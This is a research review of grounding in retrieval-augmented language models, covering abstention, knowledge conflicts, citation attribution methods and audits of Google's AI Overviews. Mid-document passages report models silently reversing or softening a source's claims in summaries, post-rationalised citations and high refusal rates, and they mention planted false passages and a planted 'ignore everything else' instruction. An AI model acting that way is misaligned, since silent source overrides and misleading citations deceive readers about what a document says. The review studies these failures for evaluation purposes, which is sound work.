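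The effect of model size varied by family. The larger Llama 3.1 was clearly better than the smaller one, but Qwen3 32B answered more readily than Qwen3 8B with either passage, so their strict accuracy was almost the same. Switching reasoning on had a more consistent effect. It increased over-answering for 10 of the 12 models and lowered strict accuracy for 10. Qwen3.5 9B was an exception, and with reasoning on it had the highest strict accuracy of all the set-ups.

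Leakage increased with size in most model families, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that larger models rely more on internal knowledge. But leakage counts only correct answers, so a larger model could answer less often without evidence and still have more leakage because more of its answers would be right. Over-answering is therefore the better measure of whether a model abstains when it should.

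### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

An early study found that larger models were more likely to ignore a passage that contradicted them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They considered only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

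memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

On questions the models had seen in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The researchers had trained these models on the answers they later replaced, so the rise partly reflects how well larger models memorise training questions. In a later test, one model had a ratio of 29.5% on its training questions but only 1.5% on questions with unfamiliar answers.

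Models trained with a retriever that returned less relevant passages later ignored their passages more often. Poor retrieval can therefore teach a generator to rely on its memory, as well as depriving it of evidence for a particular question.

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, tested 18 chat models on three tasks:

- **Unanswerable:** the passage lacks a needed detail, and the model should reply "unknown".
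- **Inconsistent:** two documents give different answers, and the model should reply "conflict".
- **Counterfactual:** the text supports a false answer to a school science question, for example that wood is magnetic, and the model should give that answer.

Every model did worse on the unanswerable passages than on the originals, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium had the largest drop, from 75.8% to 7.4%. Within the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, larger models did better, and Llama 3.1 70B beat the smaller Llama 3.1 model by 10.3 points. The paper's main finding, that larger models are not necessarily more faithful, therefore doesn't mean that larger models do worse when evidence is missing. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that includes FaithEval, describes the counterfactual task as especially difficult and says models often fall back on common knowledge.

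The clearest claim that size hurts comes from Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*. Their benchmark, ConFiQA, takes facts about well-known people, places and organisations and changes them in the accompanying text. These are the results for questions that depend on a single changed fact:

| Generator | Gave the passage's answer | Gave the real-world answer | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
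| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 25.6% | 29.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.3% | 29.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 44.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4 | 32.6% | 38.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 56.7% | 82.5% |

Bi and colleagues conclude that faithfulness to the passage tends to decline as models become larger and more advanced. Only the two Llama 2 models differ in size alone, and their faithfulness scores are about six points apart. The larger drops are between models that also differ in training.

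The scoring also doesn't count a response as following the passage if the response negates the passage's answer or includes the real one. A model that gave the passage's answer and warned that it was false would therefore be scored the same as one that ignored the passage. If newer models add such warnings more often, part of the apparent decline could be a difference in how they report a conflict.

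### What newer tests find

The models in those three studies date from 2024 or earlier. PFaithBench reuses ConFiQA questions with more recent models, giving each question once with a true passage and once with a counterfactual one. The table shows how often models gave the answer in the passage, with reasoning off:

| Generator | True passage | Counterfactual passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 29.6% |
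| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 75.6% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 89.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5% | 42.1% |

Contradiction still lowered the scores of the larger models here by more than 40 points. But the larger model in each family followed the counterfactual passage at least as often as the smaller one. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 13% of the counterfactual passages and 9% of the true ones, so more frequent abstention explains only a little of its drop.

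*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, from September 2026, found a far smaller effect. In the study, nine open models turned facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences in four languages. The researchers made counterfactual versions by replacing names, places or dates with others of the same kind. Judge models then rated each output's faithfulness to the data from 1 to 5.

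When Kimi K3 judged the outputs, those for counterfactual inputs scored 0.049 points lower than those for factual ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same outputs, the gap was 0.177. The smaller figure is more credible because Kimi agreed much better with human ratings on examples the researchers hadn't used to tune the judge's instructions (weighted kappa 0.71, compared with 0.35 for DeepSeek).

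Even the smaller penalty may come from the judge, Kimi. On the outputs that people had rated, Kimi's scores were too high by 0.35 points for factual inputs and by 0.16 for counterfactual ones, a difference of 0.19, which is almost four times the penalty. Larger models also did not depart from the false data more than smaller ones did. The penalty was about 0.02 points for the large models, 0.05 for the medium ones and 0.07 for the small ones, although scores near the maximum can hide small differences.

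The choice of facts probably explains much of the disagreement with ConFiQA. ConFiQA changes facts about famous subjects, which models are likely to remember. The Czech and Slovak facts were obscure enough that even the best model correctly classified inputs as factual, fictional or counterfactual only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. Rewriting data as a sentence also depends less on a model's memory than answering a question does. The conflict could still appear when the fact was well known. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct date, 1620.

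### Why a larger model might follow its passages less

A larger model usually remembers more facts, so more passages can contradict something it has learned. Longpre and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but a model that knows more doesn't necessarily answer from memory more often. *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) found that passages changed models' answers more easily on static facts than on changing or disputed ones. Training data presumably repeats static facts most consistently, so they should have been the most resistant if firmer memories were always harder to override. In the newer counterfactual tests, larger models also didn't generally follow passages less often, although they should know more.

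Rewards in training could explain why models answer when evidence is missing. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the average is 2p − 1, and guessing is better than abstaining only when p is above one half. Larger models guess correctly more often, so rewarding correct answers could reinforce their guessing more.

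Zhang and colleagues suggest that such rewards contribute to over-answering. Developers often use them to train reasoning, which would fit the higher rates of over-answering when reasoning is on. But the researchers didn't train large and small models with different rewards, so the study can't show that these rewards make larger models do worse.

Alignment training, which teaches models to be helpful and avoid harm, may also lead them to correct a source when they should report it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of documents. Each pair was identical except for its central claim, which agreed with the models' beliefs in one version and conflicted with them in the other. Models had to summarise each document. The faithfulness gap is the share of faithful summaries of the agreeing versions minus the share for the conflicting ones:

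| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 7.2 points | 70B: 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 | 8B: 23.2 points | 70B: 31.4 points |
| OLMo 3, after preference training | 7B: 11.3 points | 32B: 24.7 points |

This is the strongest evidence among these studies that size can reduce faithfulness. Tulu 3 70B's gap also grew during training, from 4.2 points after learning from example answers to 31.2 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. Asking for reasoning before the summary widened Llama 3.1 70B's gap to 40.7 points.

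The document's subject mattered as much as the model. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence answer instead of a summary, the average gap among open models was 30.6 points on safety and social topics, 9.5 on factual and mathematical claims, and 0.5 on subjective claims. An assistant that answers from health documents may therefore have this problem much more often than one that explains leave rules.

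Safety training explains only part of the gap. Zahraei and colleagues trained models with and without safety examples. Removing the examples improved faithfulness on safety topics by 7.5 points after DPO, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, and faithfulness on factual and mathematical claims got slightly worse. Most of the overall gap must come from other parts of training and what the model already knew.

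Models vary a great deal in how often they override the source "silently", as the paper's title puts it. On the safety topics, Tulu 3 70B reversed the source's claim without warning in 46.9% of summaries after DPO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a wider overall gap, at 32.3 points, but it reversed only 1.3% of the claims on those topics and refused the task 46.6% of the time. A refusal is inconvenient but doesn't mislead the reader. In a test with 328 real health-misinformation posts, seven models were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of the summaries they wrote without reasoning first. The most common fault was softening the claim, and only 2 of the 4,592 responses, with and without reasoning, reversed it.

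### Whether a model should follow a false passage

A model has the strongest reason to follow the source when the user wants to know what the source contains. If the model corrects a document in its summary without telling the reader, the reader cannot judge the document. Zahraei and colleagues give the example of a clinical record, which should keep the symptoms a patient reported even if they conflict with medical knowledge. The source may also be right and the model's memory out of date, and companies often use retrieval for this reason.

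Correcting the source makes more sense when the user wants to know what is true, especially if a mistake could be dangerous. *RECALL*, a benchmark from researchers at Tencent and elsewhere, addresses this need by testing whether models can distinguish reliable external text from false text. A generator that repeats a planted false passage would succeed by ConFiQA's standard but fail by RECALL's, so a low score for following counterfactual passages isn't always a fault.

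Relying on the passages raises accuracy only if they are right more often than the model's memory. Let s and m again be the probabilities that the passage and memory are right, and suppose their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds in favour of the passage are:

s(1 − m) : m(1 − s)

If s is 0.95 and m is 0.70, the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of the passage. For an elementary science fact, m might be 0.999, and the odds would be about 53 to 1 in favour of memory. Counterfactual tests built on well-known facts therefore measure how often a model follows the passage in the cases where doing so is least likely to give a true answer.

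Reporting the disagreement avoids much of this dilemma. The assistant could reply that the retrieved page allows thirty days, then add separately that this conflicts with the current handbook. The reader can still check the source and knows that something is wrong. Zahraei and colleagues accept a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer, and FaithEval's inconsistent task requires models to flag a conflict. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models intended partly for legal work, uses FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, which both reward a model for telling the reader about a problem with the evidence, but does not use the counterfactual task.

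Disclaimers also have drawbacks. If the company raises its carry-over limit to eight days, an assistant that keeps warning staff that five is more usual would annoy them and might make them doubt a correct rule. For most RAG systems, the sensible default is to give the passage's answer and add a warning only when there is good reason to doubt it. When someone asks for advice and the passage is dangerous, the correction should come first.

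### Training models to follow the passage

Bi and colleagues used DPO to teach models to prefer an answer from a counterfactual passage over the real-world answer. On single-fact questions, the share of responses that gave the passage's answer rose from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 35.8% to 69.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2 7B. Prompting was less reliable. One prompt raised the share to 77.3% for Llama 2 7B but lowered it to 32.7% for Llama 3 8B.

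They report no loss on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. That result shows little about how the trained models would treat a planted passage, because TruthfulQA's questions don't include one. The training directly rewards repeating false text, so it could well make such attacks more successful.

Forcing a model to rely on its passages can also make it misread them. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, compared ordinary generation with existing methods that use special prompts or change how the model chooses words. They separated errors in which the model kept its remembered answer from errors in which it took the wrong information from the passage:

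| Method | MuSiQue: kept memory | MuSiQue: misread passage | SQuAD: kept memory | SQuAD: misread passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Special prompts | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Changed word choice | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

Both methods reduced reliance on memory, but changing the word choice raised the total error rate from 18.8% to 21.6% on MuSiQue and from 23.5% to 25.4% on SQuAD. Special prompts lowered the total error rate to 15.4% on MuSiQue and left it almost unchanged on SQuAD. Counting only answers from memory would have made all four results look like improvements.

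An instruction to be faithful can also remove useful warnings. When Zahraei and colleagues added such an instruction to their prompts, the median model's faithfulness rose by 8.8 points, but five of the 15 models became less faithful. Gemma 3 12B had often reported the source accurately and added a disclaimer. The instruction forbade adding knowledge or opinions, and the model's faithfulness on safety and social topics fell by 26.3 points. The researchers had more success when they rebuilt the DPO training pairs so that faithful summaries of conflicting sources were preferred, which reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

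To handle missing evidence as well, a model needs training examples of both answering and abstaining. Zhang, Peng and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for answering when the passage was sufficient and abstaining when given the altered version. Strict accuracy rose from 30.0% to 61.0% on questions that need several facts and from 39.5% to 75.3% on single-fact questions. The model also followed counterfactual passages in 47.0% of cases, up from 29.6%.

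The pairing was necessary because, when all the examples of answering came from multi-fact questions and all the examples of abstaining came from single-fact ones, the model learned to recognise the type of question. It then answered 63.4% of the multi-fact questions without enough evidence, and abstained on 61.7% of the single-fact questions when the passage contained the answer. A higher proportion of answering examples increased over-answering, and a higher proportion of abstaining examples made models too cautious.

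After the paired training, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, changed little, from 36.1% to 36.6%, but Qwen3 4B's fell from 34.9% to 31.0%. Developers who train a model this way should test its other abilities as well as its grounding.

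## Whether the cited passage is the one the model used

Support-based scores can't show whether the leave assistant got "five days" from the handbook it cites or from its training. To find out, researchers change something in the prompt or inside the model and see whether the answer or the citation changes.

### Citations that follow planted words

Wallat and colleagues call a citation post-rationalised if the model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that seems to agree. They tested for this in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. Cohere's standard prompt has the model pick the passages worth citing, write the answer without citations, and then write it again with citations.

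The model answered questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The added phrase alone contains no information about penguins, so a model that cites the altered passage for it is probably matching words.

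| Where the researchers added the phrase | How often the model cited that passage |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These shares cover only the new answers that repeated the original phrase, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

The paper concludes that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, but its test measures only how easily planted words attract a citation. A model could choose citations by matching words, which is unreliable, and its original citation could still name the passage it used. A citation that doesn't change when words are planted is also weak evidence that the model used the cited passage, because the model may have answered from memory and attached the citation afterwards. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model.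 They also assume that the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, which they could not check without examining the model's internals.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and added a control that measured how often the model cited the same passage with nothing planted in it. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

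Planting words in relevant but uncited passages moved the citation in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a set of web questions. The control rate was zero, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt exactly.

The control matters more for passages that the model already cites for another claim. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because they had a citation, so if any citation of the passage counts, the rate is 100% without planting and 79% to 90% with it. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted phrase itself, so their 55% may not include citations for other claims.

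The drop from 57% to 14% could come from differences between the experiments, so it doesn't show that Qwen's citations are more faithful than Command R+'s. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so Qwen could cite the altered source only by dropping the original, while Command R+ could cite both. The planted phrases and the scoring also differed.

Khan and Bhuyan's comparison within the Qwen family is cleaner. They tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. On Natural Questions, the agents' citations moved in 12.8% to 14.7% of cases, about as often as the original model's. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, so rewarding correct answers seems to have little effect on how often citations move.

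### Removing passages

A more direct test of causal attribution is to remove a passage and see whether the model's answer changes. This works badly when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose the prompt contains the current handbook passage and an intranet page that repeats the rule. The model answers "five days" with probability 0.9 if it has either passage or both, and 0.2 if it has neither, so removing only one passage doesn't change the probability.

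Leave-one-out attribution removes each passage in turn and records the fall in probability. Removing the handbook passage leaves the intranet page, so the probability stays at 0.9 and the handbook's score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The intranet page also scores 0. Read literally, the scores mean neither passage mattered, although together they raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.9.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by adding the passages one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one adds:

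| Order | Added by the handbook passage | Added by the intranet page |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook first | 0.7 | 0 |
| Intranet first | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.7, the full effect of the passages. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that the model would give this answer without the passages, using what it learned about leave policies in training, clues in the question or a lucky guess, so it isn't credited to any passage. This doesn't mean that a fifth of the answer came from training.

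Removal tests measure whether an answer depends on a passage, so they can't show where the model actually got the answer. If a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" with probability 0.99 with or without the passages, both methods give every passage a score of zero. They do so even if the model copied the word from one of the passages, because it would otherwise have answered from memory. The equal split between the handbook and the intranet page has the same limit. It follows from the symmetry of the numbers, and each would still score 0.35 if the model had used only one of them.

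Repeated facts are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports, filings and papers. In 19.5% of the test questions from one benchmark, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the labelled location, often in a sentence restating a value from a chart. The true share is probably higher, because the language model used to identify these copies missed some. Two people rechecked 15 of the questions it had marked as having no copies and found copies in two.

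The researchers then took questions that each model had answered correctly and hid either the labelled location or every known copy of the fact:

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the labelled location hidden | Still correct with every known copy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3 4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

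For 41% to 56% of these answers, hiding one location would have suggested that the model didn't need the document, even though it needed the fact. The answers that the model still gave with every known copy hidden may have come from memory, guessing or copies that the labelling missed. The samples are small, but the gap is large for all four models. A developer who removes a cited passage and sees no change should therefore look for copies before concluding that the citation is false.

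Shapley values also cause a problem when passages are duplicated, because the copies share the credit. If ten passages repeated the leave rule, each would get 0.07, and a tool that displayed only sources scoring above 0.1 would show none of them. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats this dilution as an advantage because it aims to pay the creators of documents and reward original material. For an employee who wants to check a rule, it would be better to group the copies and give the group a single score of 0.7.

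The exact calculation also needs a result for every combination of passages. Five passages have 32 combinations and 20 have more than a million, so *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes it as feasible only for small numbers of documents.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effect of each part of the prompt from a modest number of random removals. The method usually works on sentences and has four steps:

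1. The model answers the question with the full context.
2. The software removes a random selection of sentences, keeping each with probability one half, and calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answer from what remains. It repeats this 32 to 256 times.
3. It fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from which sentences were present.
4. The weight of each sentence in the formula is its score.

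The formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original answer, v is 1 if a sentence is kept and 0 if it is removed, and w is the sentence's weight. The left-hand side converts p, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number of any size, because a sum of weights can fall outside that range. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This suits the data, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it is why few runs are enough. In one of the paper's examples, ContextCite needed 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 98. Each run also takes less compute than writing a new answer, since the model only scores existing text.

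In the leave example, the converted values are −1.39 with neither passage and 2.20 with either or both. Ignoring the penalty, the best-fitting formula gives each passage a weight of 1.79, so ContextCite splits the credit equally, as the Shapley value does. But a sum of weights can't represent the fact that either passage alone is enough, so the fitted formula predicts a probability of 0.38 with neither passage, when the true figure is 0.2.

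The problem gets worse with more copies, because the probability of the answer falls only when a run removes all of them. With ten copies, that happens once in 1,024 runs on average, so there is about a 3% chance that it happens in at least one of 32 runs. ContextCite would therefore almost certainly report that none of the ten passages mattered.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on two sets of questions and one of news summaries. They measured how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing sentences at random. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three methods that need less computation, including one based on the embedding similarity between the answer and each sentence. Another, based on the model's attention weights, did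 nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama but poorly on Phi-3.

ContextCite also ranked planted instructions, such as a command to ignore everything else, as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is close to an ideal case for a removal test, because the instruction has a large effect that nothing else in the prompt would produce.

### Citations from the model's own probabilities

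*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) presents LoDIT, a method meant to avoid the delay of repeated runs by producing citations while the model writes. LoDIT labels the passages in the prompt with short codes such as "AA" and "BB". Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which it uses to choose the next token. LoDIT reads the codes' logits at each step, even though the model isn't about to write the codes. It cites a passage for a sentence if the passage's code scores above 3 for more than 75% of the sentence's tokens. For example, if the code for the current handbook passage scored above 3 on seven of a sentence's eight tokens and the code for the booking passage did so on two, LoDIT would cite only the handbook passage.

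The logits of an ordinary model are too biased towards particular codes and positions for this to work well. Albarede and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 examples, training it to give a code a logit of 4 if the reference answer cited that passage and 2 if the passage was merely present. The finished system took about 0.40 seconds per question on the ASQA dataset, compared with 0.77 seconds for a version that ran the model both with and without the passages.

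The paper's evidence doesn't establish its claim that the scores capture causal influence. The training labels mark which passages ought to be cited, and the evaluation measures whether the cited passages support the answer. A model that answered from memory could still learn to give a high logit to the code of a supporting passage. Even on the support-based measure, LoDIT's citations scored higher than those of the same Llama model with conventional citation training on only one of three datasets. Its combined score, which also counts correct answers and appropriate refusals, was higher on all three.

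### Asking the model which passage mattered

The easiest test would be to ask the model. Naphade (2026) did this in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, using Llama 3.1 70B and 200 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Each question came with about nine web documents, some arguing for "yes" and others for "no". The model had to name the document whose removal would have the most impact. Naphade then removed each document in turn and recorded which removal changed the probability of "yes" the most.

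The two matched on 26% of the questions. Random choice would match on roughly 11%, so the model's reports contained some information, but they were usually wrong.

The result is partly due to how influence was measured. Across the full dataset of 1,635 questions, the documents changed this model's answer only 12% of the time. On many questions, removing any single document may have made almost no difference, so the choice of "most influential" document would be nearly arbitrary. Leave-one-out is even less reliable when documents repeat each other's arguments. A more informative measure would be how often the model named the right document when one clearly had a large effect.

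Another of Naphade's results complicates the leave example's assumption that a second copy adds nothing. When all the documents opposed Llama's initial answer, rewordings of a single document changed that answer on 69.8% of questions, compared with 62.9% for distinct documents. Repetition can evidently make a model more likely to accept a claim, and when it does, each copy has an effect of its own.

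### Tracing a citation inside the model

*How Do LLMs Cite?* looks for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that control whether it adds a citation. The model answered each simple factual question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", twice, once with a document that stated the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same structure. The prompt included an instruction to cite the document only if the model had used it.

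The researchers then used activation patching, which copies the output of one internal component from one run into the other. If this changes the model's preference for starting a citation, the component contributes to the decision. They measured the preference as the logit of an opening square bracket minus that of a full stop, and scored each component as follows:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

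Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and copying one component's output from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises the −2 to −0.5. That restores 1.5 of the 6-point difference, so the component's score is 0.25.

No single component controlled citation. In the first layer, the model appeared to mark the name "Uganda" in the document, and attention heads then carried the mark to the same name in the question. Components in layers 10 to 20 passed the signal on, and later ones raised the logit of the bracket. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring any single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%, so the process seems to need several conditions at once.

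The researchers also strengthened or weakened these components directly. Multiplying the outputs of the components that favoured citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of another set by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, where the model had to cite exactly the right documents out of several, strengthening the components raised its success rate only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

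The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the main influences on the citation. Citing may therefore be a separate process from answering, based largely on whether the document and the question name the same thing. That would explain why planted words attract citations. But the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was also the most obvious difference between the two runs. A document that discusses Uganda without naming its capital would better test whether the model checks for more than a matching name. The study also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, and it covered only one small model, so it can't show how often the answer and the citation come from different sources.

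### Steering between passages and memory

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for an internal signal of whether a model follows its passages or its memory. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the same questions with and without a false passage, such as one stating that the capital of France is Lyon. They kept questions that a model answered correctly from memory but wrongly with the passage. In the layer where the two runs differed most, they averaged the model's internal states at the end of the prompt and subtracted one average from the other:

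v = average state without the passage − average state with the passage

While the model processes a new prompt, the researchers add a multiple of v to its state at that point. A positive multiple pushes the model towards answering from memory, and a negative one towards answering from the passage. On questions with altered passages, pushing Gemma 2 9B towards memory raised the share of answers from memory from 32.8% to 80.9%. Pushing Qwen3 8B towards the passage raised the share of answers taken from the passage from 36.7% to 56.0%.

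They then applied the same directions, without refitting them, to two RAG benchmarks. RGB supplies deliberately false passages and counts the false answer as a success, while CRAG supplies ordinary web results:

| Model | RGB, before and after steering | CRAG, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% → 82.0% | 23.7% → 25.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0% → 79.0% | 27.5% → 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.0% → 88.0% | 26.6% → 27.7% |
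| Mistral 7B | 81.0% → 86.0% | 27.3% → 28.5% |

The large gains were on the benchmark where repeating false text counts as correct, so steering carries the same risk from planted passages as Bi and colleagues' training. On realistic search results, the gain was at most 2.5 points. Steering also lowered accuracy when there was no conflicting passage to follow, to between 85.5% and 91.7% on four sets of questions that the unsteered model always answered correctly.

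Steering changes how much a model relies on its passages as a whole, so it can't show which passage an answer came from. A developer might instead try to use the steering direction to detect from the model's state whether a particular answer came from memory, but Lou and colleagues didn't test that use.

### Why these tests rarely reach commercial products

| Method | Access it needs | Runs for each answer |
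|---|---|---|
| Planting words | Control of the passages | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | Control of the passages | 1 per passage, plus the original |
| Exact Shapley values | Control of the passages | 1 per combination of passages |
| ContextCite | Control of the passages and the probability of a given answer | 32 to 256 |
| LoDIT | A fine-tuned model and its logits | 1 |
| Activation patching | The model's internal states | 1 per component tested |
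| Steering | The model's internal states | 1, once the direction is known |

Someone testing a commercial search product from outside usually has none of this access. The product shows an answer and some links, but often not the exact passages the model received. The tester can't remove one passage while holding the others fixed, and asking the question again may trigger a different search.

A company that builds its own assistant on a closed model is in a better position because it controls the passages. Yuan and colleagues could test GPT-6.1 Sol without internal access by hiding parts of a document and checking whether the answer was still correct. But if the provider doesn't reveal the probability of a given answer, the company has to estimate it by asking repeatedly. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 answers. Explaining a single answer using leave-one-out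 with ten passages would then take about 1,100 answers.

The provider of a closed model could run any of these tests itself, though doing so for every answer would add cost and delay. For the leave assistant, a spot check may be enough. The company could change "five" to "eight" in every copy of the rule in a test collection and ask the question again. If the assistant still says "five", it isn't relying on the handbook, even if it cites it.

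## Audits of deployed search and research products

An outside auditor who sees only the answer and its links can check whether a linked page supports the answer, but can rarely tell whether retrieval or generation caused a failure. If the leave assistant answers "five days" and links to the booking passage, the retriever may have missed the current rule, or the generator may have used that rule but attached the wrong link.

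In *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* (*The New York Times*, 2026), Mickle, Metz and colleagues report an error in AI Overviews, the answers that Google's Gemini models write at the top of search results. When asked what year Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google replied that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among 165 inductees. The generator may have misread the list, or it may have received only a part of the page that doesn't mention Ma, which would make this a retrieval failure.

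In the first well-known audit of this kind, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Most later audits use models as graders.

### A new model behind Google's AI Overviews

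At the newspaper's request, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. It ran them in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3. GPT-5 judged whether each AI Overview gave the right answer, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited text supported each claim (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*).

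| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that their links didn't fully support | 37% | 56% |

Multiplying the two rows gives the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported. This share was about 54% for Gemini 2 (0.85 × 0.63) and about 40% for Gemini 3 (0.91 × 0.44). Oumi reports 39% for Gemini 3 and found support for 67% of the model's individual claims. More answers were correct with Gemini 3, but readers could fully check fewer of them.

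The two rows measure different parts of an overview. An overview counts as correct if it answers the question, but as fully supported only if the links back every claim in it. Gemini 3 could therefore have scored worse on support just by adding more details.

Between October and February, Google may also have changed how it searches, which passages it gives the model or how it attaches links. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the model, let alone that of model size. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that Google Search was probably running Flash, a lighter version of Gemini 3. The controlled tests described earlier, by contrast, usually found better grounding in larger models within the same family.

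Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't resemble real searches. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on Google's corrected version, which addresses the complaint about wrong answers but not the one about real searches. The Decoder adds that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during screening, so ordinary searches probably produce fewer errors.

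The objection matters most for the article's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This assumes that every search produces an overview, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found one for only 13.7% of trending searches. At that rate, the estimate would be about 7 million an hour, even if everyday questions were as hard as SimpleQA's.

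The support figures come from a scorer that Oumi built and had not released, so outsiders couldn't rerun the test. A person checked the scorer's verdicts on 25 correct overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Three percent of 25 is less than one overview, so these rates are presumably for individual claims. The sample is also small enough that a fault affecting one overview in ten would have a 7% chance of not appearing in it.

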